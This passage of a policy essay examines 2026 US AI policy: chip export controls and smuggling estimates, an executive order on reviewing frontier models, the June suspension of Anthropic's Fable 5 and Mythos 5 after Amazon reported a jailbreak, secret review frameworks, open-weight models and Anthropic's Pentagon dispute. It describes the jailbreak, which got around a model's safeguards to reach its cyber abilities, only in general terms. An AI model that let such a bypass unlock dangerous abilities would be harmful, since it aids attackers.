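Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips while BIS tightened the rules on sales to China. Chinese developers that could not buy the chips could apparently rent time on them in those countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this by requiring exporters to get a license if they know that a foreign data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an arms embargo.

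National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out what that threshold means in chips. Set beside the allowance for small orders in the Diffusion Rule, it is strict:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Yearly imports per buyer without a license, Diffusion Rule | Chips that exceed the 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1,699 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 747 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 498 | 223 |

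The new limit covers computing power rented to Chinese and similar companies, while the old one covered all buyers in most of the world. Unless officials raise the limits, both allow fewer chips with each new generation.

Sellers must now check their customers' customers. If a foreign data center will not say who owns the companies that rent from it, BIS will presume the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data center can also need a license long after it bought its chips, if it begins to serve Chinese companies. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license regardless of purpose, unless the recipient is American-owned.

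The same document formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. So an administration that had opposed Biden's worldwide system built part of a new one eighteen months later, to address the same problem with Southeast Asian data centers that Biden's officials had tried to fix. This is the best evidence for Ball's view that such rules grow no matter who is in office. It is also evidence that the problem was real, because officials with very different politics concluded they had to address it.

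The legal basis for restricting remote access is doubtful. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, BIS used to say its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. It had also urged Congress to pass a bill giving it authority over remote access, but the bill has not become law. BIS now says that rentals in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center's capacity have been illegal since 2023, and that violators should report themselves. Companies that relied on the old guidance have reason to complain.

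BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Treating the government as a single actor works poorly when one department approves chip sales to China and two other bodies write the rule that limits Chinese access to chips elsewhere.

### The bills in Congress

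In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H200) and similar chips for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips or monitor inventories after export. The Match Act would have American officials first negotiate with allies and then impose controls on foreign makers of chipmaking machines, such as the Dutch company ASML.

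The bills would address one of Ball's complaints, since elected members would vote on rules that agencies have so far written alone. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for an earlier version of the Overwatch Act, which would have given Congress 30 days to block individual licenses. But members can hardly reject a defense package, so folding the bills into one would secure only a weak kind of consent. Tiahrt (2026), in the conservative column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues that the package should leave chip controls out.

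A scandal also helped advance the bills. American intelligence officials reportedly suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, of working for China, and Huang acknowledged an undisclosed relationship with her. Huang resigned in November, and the board brought him back eleven days later, after Trump pressed for his return. Controls that had stalled for a year advanced quickly after a shock, which fits the pattern Higgs described.

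### The cost to American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership*, a study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the most careful estimate of what export controls cost American companies. The researchers used supply-chain data to find the American companies that sold to 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that BIS had put on its restricted lists, then compared those suppliers with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry.

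When BIS listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell by 2.5 percent more than expected. Affected suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value, and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would pass goods on to listed ones. Over three years they did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. The listed Chinese companies turned to new Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign suppliers that the controls did not cover.

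These results support two predictions of the small-government case: that the controls would hurt the industry they were meant to protect, and that other suppliers would step in. But the study covers lists of named companies, and most of its data predate the chip thresholds. The main cause of loss in the study, a lack of other customers, also applies poorly to AI chips, because, as Ball points out, the leading American AI companies could not get enough of them. The $130 billion is a fall in share values, and the study does not estimate what the country gained in security.

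According to its recent accounts, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, but it has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

### How much computing power China has

Smuggling is hard to measure because successful smugglers leave few records. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates it in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news investigations allege left legal supply chains. It reduces that figure to account for false reports and failed deliveries, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each seems to sell.

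The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the second about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the computing power in China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Two other estimates are similar, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of them provided much of the method for Epoch's count of dealers and the starting figures for the other. Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

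Huang conceded at his Senate hearing that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said this happened through "our customers' customers' customer." He denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken any rule.

Even counting smuggled chips, China is far behind the United States in AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. The median smuggling estimate would add about 3 percentage points. By location, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* gives higher absolute figures, partly because it includes rented foreign capacity. One of its analysts added up the supply and reached about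 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much power China's AI workloads need and reached 2.8 million, though he warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Chinese production has not made up for the chips that export controls block. Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It thinks the share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory limit what China can make for itself, so they seem to matter at least as much as controls on finished chips.

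Chinese developers have described the shortage too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In December 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less computing power. Such statements are fairly credible because companies that want customers rarely admit weakness, although a foreign embargo is also a convenient excuse.

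None of this isolates the effect of the controls. American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway, and China reduced its own supply by limiting the H20. But the shortage, the large market for smuggled chips and the high demand for rented ones suggest that Chinese companies would have bought far more chips if they could have.

### The case for the controls

Supporters of the controls first argue that, while chips are in short supply, each one Nvidia sells in China is one that an American developer cannot have. Ball, who doubts much else about the policy, finds this persuasive. He imagines Altman or Amodei explaining that they could train larger models or lower their prices if Nvidia had not sold a million chips to China, and he doubts that Washington would tolerate such sales for long.

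Computing power limits how large a model a developer can train, how many experiments it can run and how many copies of a finished model can work at once. In an April 2025 submission to the government, Anthropic argued that the first country to build powerful AI would gain a decisive advantage, and that controls would do the most good while Chinese chips were still inferior. It supported the ban on the H20 and warned that delaying the Diffusion Rule would give China time to smuggle chips through other countries. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, but later evidence of smuggling through Malaysia supports that warning.

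Supporters also respond to the charge of failure, arguing that the controls worked where the government applied them and that the failures came from weak enforcement and sudden reversals. BIS left the rental market largely open for eighteen months after it dropped the Diffusion Rule. The New York Times reported that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, then passed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Commerce Department, which says it followed proper procedure, did not restrict exports to Megaspeed until November 2026.

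The H200 decision could have weakened the controls more than smuggling had. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. That is a third more than Epoch's median estimate of all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025, and the approved chips would have increased China's computing power by more than 40 percent. None of them had shipped by May, and Nvidia later stopped selling the H200 to China. On this view, the remedy is a larger BIS budget, chip tracking, and controls set in statute so that a president cannot trade them away.

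A skeptic can reply that public choice theory predicts underfunded agencies and policy reversals. If a policy works only with steady enforcement under several presidents, its supporters should judge it by the enforcement it is likely to get. This is Demsetz's fair point about comparing institutions that could exist. But an imperfect control can still be worth having. The median estimate is that smuggled chips account for only about 3 percent of the world's computing power.

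The skeptic also has no private substitute for export controls, so rejecting them means giving up the aim of keeping advanced chips from rival countries. Companies and courts can deal with some of the harm from an unsafe product, but no company has a reason to refuse a profitable and legal sale because it would strengthen a rival country. Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply with the controls so that it could keep selling them.

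### Whether powerful AI comes soon or late

Export controls on chips reduce a rival's supply at once, but much of their harm comes later, because they also give the rival a protected home market and a strong reason to build its own industry. Suppose that without controls, a rival country would add 100 units of computing power this year, and its annual additions would grow by 30 percent a year. Controls cut this year's addition to 30 units, but growth in domestic production then raises additions by 60 percent a year. The rival adds less computing power than it would have without controls in each of the first six years, and more from the seventh year on. By the end of the ninth year, its total stock is also larger.

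In this example, the controls succeed if the decisive developments in AI come within six years. If they come after fifteen, the controls have helped to create a stronger competitor and lost American companies a large market. The same policy with the same loopholes can be wise or disastrous depending on a date nobody knows. Ball described the 2022 decision in almost those words.

His example of the late case is Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery to itself in the late eighteenth century. Parliament banned exports of the machines and stopped skilled workers from emigrating. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in the industry, emigrated to America anyway, and Francis Cabot Lowell visited British factories and memorized the designs. Within a few decades American output rivaled Britain's, and Americans were selling machines to countries that could not easily buy British ones. A reader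 of his essay replied that China had kept the secret of silk for a thousand years. A modern chip factory may be closer to silk, because it depends on equipment and suppliers that nobody can reproduce from memory.

The growth rates in the example are invented, and the real ones are in dispute. Epoch's forecast for Huawei suggests that the harmful phase will not begin before 2028 if the controls on memory and equipment hold. Events in 2026 also favor the supporters on timing. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that powerful AI might arrive by 2027, and within a year it had a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. Someone who accepts both points should want the existing controls enforced for the next few years, even if he expects officials to do it badly. The case for siding with Brookings and selling the chips is much stronger for someone who thinks AI will matter mainly as an ordinary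 industry that spreads slowly over decades.

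## Government limits on who may use the most capable models

Chip controls limit what a rival country can build. In 2026 the US government also began to limit who could use finished American models, including customers in the US. Whether such limits make sense depends largely on how much a country gains and risks when more people use a technology.

### The value and danger of wide access

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more from adopting a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it. Technologies of this kind, such as electricity and the computer, can improve work in almost every industry, but the gains come slowly because businesses have to reorganize and train people to use them.

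Ding supports this with the history of three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools through American factories and a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. It didn't, and Ding attributes this to American businesses using computers in more industries.

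If Ding is right, a government that wants national advantage from AI should care about its use in clinics and machine shops as much as about the leading laboratory. An interruption of a few weeks does little direct damage to a process that takes decades. The greater danger is that businesses will hesitate to rebuild their work around a model that officials can switch off. But three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and his theory concerns long-run economic growth. Someone who expects AI to give one country a decisive military lead within a few years can accept his account of history and still want to restrict access.

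The main argument for these limits is that wide access gives more people the means to cause mass harm. A model that helps a bank repair its software can also help a thief break in. Suppose that one user in a million would use a model to attack a power grid if given access. A group of 10,000 approved users would have about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, while a group of 100 million would include about a hundred. For cyberattacks, the order of access also matters, because defenders who get a model first can repair flaws before attackers use them. Delaying wider access helps much less against biological weapons, because a software update cannot fix people's vulnerability to disease.

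Security agencies have a reason to give the danger too much weight, because they fear being blamed for an attack. A department that promotes trade has the opposite bias, because it hears from exporters every week and other agencies would be blamed for most attacks. The events of 2026 fit this pattern poorly. The Commerce Department, which both promotes and restricts exports, issued the harshest order, and the Treasury Secretary took a leading role because he feared attacks on banks.

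### From Mythos to the executive order

Anthropic set the first limit itself in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos model only to selected companies, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. By early June about 200 companies had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic held back a valuable product without being ordered to, which supports the small-government view that companies can act responsibly. But it also decided alone who would get the best available tool for finding weaknesses in the world's software.

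The White House struggled to settle on a response. Trump postponed an executive order in May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). An early outline would have given the government 90 days to assess a model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The version he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, cut this to 30 days.

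The text, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, sets up the following process:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- Developers may ask for a decision on a model they are still building.
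- They may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners."
- The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but this does not affect any power that officials have under other laws.

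Early readers accepted the denial that the order created a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. A commentary in Just Security argued that the president could not have created a licensing system through the order, because it invoked no statute that would allow one and the courts would quickly block it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department identified a statute to support licensing.

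### Eighteen days in June

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Anthropic had spent the previous weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

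Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found what they considered a jailbreak, or a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon had a stake in Anthropic's success because it is a major investor in the company and supplies much of its computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

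On Friday, June 12, after a series of tense calls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to send either model abroad or to let any foreign national use it, even inside the United States. The requirement took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

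On June 26 the department let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

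### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter gave as its reason a fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. He added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks.

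Other officials described a breakdown of trust. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that they had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the new executive order, and thought the company brushed off their concerns. It also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. Sacks wrote that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. A senior official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, also reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos.

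Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was dangerous. Fable 5 was fit for public use only if its safeguards held, and a well-informed partner now reported that they had failed. Given all this, officials who knew that their own networks were unprepared had some reason to seek more time.

Anthropic disputed nearly every part of this account. It said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release and that the letter contained no details of the security concern. A person close to the company told Fox Business that in their first call, officials had only demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. A spokesperson told Albergotti that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak.

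Anthropic objected mainly on technical grounds, arguing that weaker public models could already do everything described in Amazon's report. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic also doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new.

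The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the technical question. Its later tests found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the reported abilities as short of the cutting edge. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's own testing center judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. None of this evidence is fully independent, though. Anthropic wanted to offer its product again, and at least one of the signers' employers, Nvidia, had early access to Mythos.

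Officials did not have the later tests on June 12, and a short pause can be sensible even if a warning turns out to be weak. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *H* the extra harm the model would then do before anyone could fix it, and *C* the cost of the pause to users. The pause is worthwhile if

*p·H* > *C*

Suppose an eighteen-day pause costs users $300 million and officials think there is a 5 percent chance the warning is right. The pause makes sense if the extra harm, *H*, would exceed $6 billion, which is conceivable for an attack on banks. But *H* counts only harm that criminals could not do with models already on the market. If those models offer the same help, *H* is close to zero and the pause is not justified, however credible the warning. Anthropic reported making this comparison, at least for GPT-5.5, in its statement that same Friday. The officials' best reply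 is that they could not responsibly rely on the company's own comparison.

The order's restriction by nationality is harder to defend. An American criminal who gets around a safeguard is as dangerous as a foreign one, yet under the letter he could have kept using Fable 5, while cancer researchers in Canada could not. Officials restricted foreign nationals because that is what export-control law lets them do, and American criminals lost access only because Anthropic shut everyone out.

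### A doubtful legal basis

The letter relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal case plausible but shows that it depends on what the government was controlling.

Export controls would most easily apply to the model's weights, a technology that someone could send abroad. Because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, such a control would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to repair the safeguards. The government could instead argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use hacking tools. That argument would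 justify a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards were failing to stop such answers.

A ban on all foreign access has the weakest legal support. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

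Anthropic complied, and the controls ended before a court could test these arguments. This is a problem for anyone who counts on judges to restrain officials, because the government can get what it wants with a weak legal case if it only needs a few weeks. A company that faces criminal penalties and has just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public can hardly ignore the order while it waits for a ruling.

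### GPT-5.6 and approval without a statute

The next limits applied to OpenAI, which had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26 and had been showing them to officials for about a month. At the government's request, it began with about 20 companies instead. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says only that OpenAI had shared the participants' names with officials. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wide release, but objected that they kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and said they should not become normal practice.

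The wider release followed on July 9, after what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a green light from the administration. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman called the talks with Lutnick and Bessent a "collaborative back and forth" and said they had led to many changes.

This is fairly plainly de facto licensing. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls on Anthropic, he wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5." A company that applies for an ordinary license usually knows the criteria, gets a written decision and can appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI had to satisfy officials without those protections.

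If fear of blame governs such decisions, officials should be strict and slow to approve models. The record so far is mixed. Officials restricted Fable 5 within about a day of Jassy's call, which fits this theory, but Anthropic got its approval after eighteen days and OpenAI got its approval about six weeks after it began showing officials its models. Customers knew what they were missing and complained loudly, which gave officials a reason to approve. The same officials might be much slower with a model that nobody has used yet.

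### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Axios that they met the deadline, but the official would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On August 4, officials went through the framework with invited companies and said they did not plan to publish it.

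Much of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national-security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

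People who disagree on most other issues criticized the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that secret, voluntary rules could not regulate the world's most important technology (Fortune, 2026). In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warns that a lack of accountability would reduce public trust in the government.

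The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework secret. Publishing the tests would reveal to foreign governments which abilities worry U.S. officials, and would let developers train models to pass. But Tech Policy Press points out that officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a general threshold, so that developers would know whether the review applied to them.

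The secrecy may also favor large companies. Officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports the coalition's argument that this entrenches the biggest developers. The effect on developers is probably modest for now, since those with less advanced models seem to fall outside the framework. The choice of trusted partners could matter more, because a company with early access to the best model can repair and improve its products weeks before its competitors. The companies that Fortune named as having early access to Mythos were among the largest in the world.

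The White House changed direction again on September 29, when Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord under which the companies would monitor their own models and pay for outside audits. Trump called this "self-policing," according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed with officials to hire external auditors by the end of December and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January 2027.

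The accord is much closer to what small-government writers want than the June letter was. But it did not repeal the law behind that letter, so the Commerce Department could send another. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders have had little way to tell which later models went through it or how long officials took.

### What the episode shows about government competence

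Skeptics of government see the June order as close to a perfect example of what they object to. In an essay on what it calls the Fable fiasco, the R Street Institute complains that officials relied on a third party's claim and used export controls without published criteria or notice. It says such conduct discredits export controls even for their proper purposes. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the same bureau was letting powerful chips go to China "in exchange for a cut of the take." He thought Biden's proposed rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

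Personal anger may also have played a part. An official told Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us" (*They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, although Jassy's warning had covered them. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken the charge that officials singled Anthropic out. However, the government had threatened Anthropic with prosecution and only made a request of OpenAI.

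Supporters of oversight blame the lack of a proper statute. Anthropic's statement of June 12 endorsed a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, concedes that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos. It warns that a president could secretly use such a power to name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic one, or to hold back a model that competes with a company in which his family has invested. The article proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER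 Act, which would put oversight under civilian leadership, according to Fortune (2026).

This explanation is only partly convincing. Officials did have a process for Fable 5, since they had helped to test it before its release, but they had no rule for a problem that appeared afterward. A statute could supply one by stating who decides, on what evidence and for how long. But the export-control act is also a statute, and Congress deliberately exempted it from the usual notice and public comment. Legislators who expect emergencies tend to give officials wide discretion, and a new AI law might do the same. Supporters of oversight need a law with firm limits, which is harder to pass than one without them.

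Defenders of the order can point to its results. Within eighteen days, Anthropic had added a safeguard and promised the government more early access, staff and computing power for testing. It had also begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale scores each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. If officials had applied the first criterion on June 12, they would have had to ask whether weaker models could do the same.

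Those are real gains for a short interruption, though smaller than they look. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had already agreed to part of this. If its account of the jailbreak is right, the new classifier mostly blocks routine defensive work, so the country lost useful capabilities and gained little security. The government might also have gotten the same repair by asking, and the two sides flatly disagree about whether it asked and Anthropic refused.

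### Allied governments

The June letter made no exception for allies, although even the withdrawn Diffusion Rule had put 18 friendly countries in a favored tier. British officials faced the same limits as Russian ones, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards only weeks earlier. The department began restoring access to Mythos 5 on June 26, starting with American organizations. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its partners abroad.

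This contradicted another of the administration's policies, a program Trump created in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). A foreign ministry or hospital that buys such a package now has to consider that the US government might suddenly cut off its access without having to disclose why. The R Street Institute thinks this consequence should worry national-security officials more than the jailbreak did.

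Eighteen days is too short to show whether foreign customers will go elsewhere, and few suppliers can match the best American models. The framework has not reassured these customers. Axios' sources did not know whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, and Conner says it is an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments at all. An ally that expects to get new models late has a reason to fund its own, even if they are worse. Under Ding's theory, the United States would then lose more than sales, because much of the potential gain from allied adoption would come through years of shared standards and skills.

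### Open-weight models

The August framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exemption pleases small developers and people who want AI to spread. It also leaves a large gap, because officials cannot recall a published model the way they recalled Fable 5.

Reviewing closed models while exempting open ones is hard to justify by danger alone. A closed model keeps its safeguards, and its developer can monitor customers and ban abusive ones, so an open model with the same abilities would be riskier. The exemption makes more sense if open models stay well behind the frontier, because other tools would then already allow any harm they could help with.

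In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, used that test in a report on open weights. The report recommended measuring the risk that open models add beyond that from closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, and advised the government to keep watching and be ready to act. Mythos has strengthened the case for acting at some point, because it showed that a model can acquire alarming cyber abilities faster than most officials expected.

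Proposed limits differ in when they apply. One could require developers to submit a model for testing before they publish its weights, because no one can stop its spread afterward. Small developers might find this much harder than large ones, and the government would need the statutory authority it lacked for closed models. The Center for American Progress expects that a president might try to restrict open models under another law, and wants disclosure and court review to apply whichever law the president uses.

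Other proposals target Chinese models. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned imports of AI technology from China. Critics read it as making it a crime to download a DeepSeek model. Such a ban could protect American users from hidden flaws or foreign influence. It would do little against misuse, because the US government cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, and an import rule would not deter someone planning a cyberattack. Businesses that obeyed the ban would lose a cheap alternative to American models, which the US government had already shown it could switch off.

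## Military contracts and the prospect of state ownership

The government also buys AI, and when it issued the June export order, it was already in court with Anthropic over the terms of a sale. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. During the dispute, officials threatened to compel the company to work for them, which would have been a step toward state control of a frontier developer.

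### Two limits in a contract

Judge Rita Lin set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Defense Department gave the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed officials to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

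In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal decisions and surveillance. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions, which a better model might fix. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, a problem that would grow as models improved.

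In February 2026 a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, limits on those uses would have barely constrained the department, and the disagreement was mainly over who had the right to set them.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had ordered in January that every AI contract include the "lawful use" clause. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept it. He said that if Amodei refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

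Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3.

### What the designation means in law

The government normally applies the label "supply-chain risk" to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, which is why two courts could reach opposite results. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the definitions differ.

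| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
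| Result | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

The designation that survived is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. It lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. An aircraft maker, for example, could not use Claude to design a fighter but could still use it to design an airliner. Under Hegseth's announcement, the same company would have had to drop Claude or give up its military contracts.

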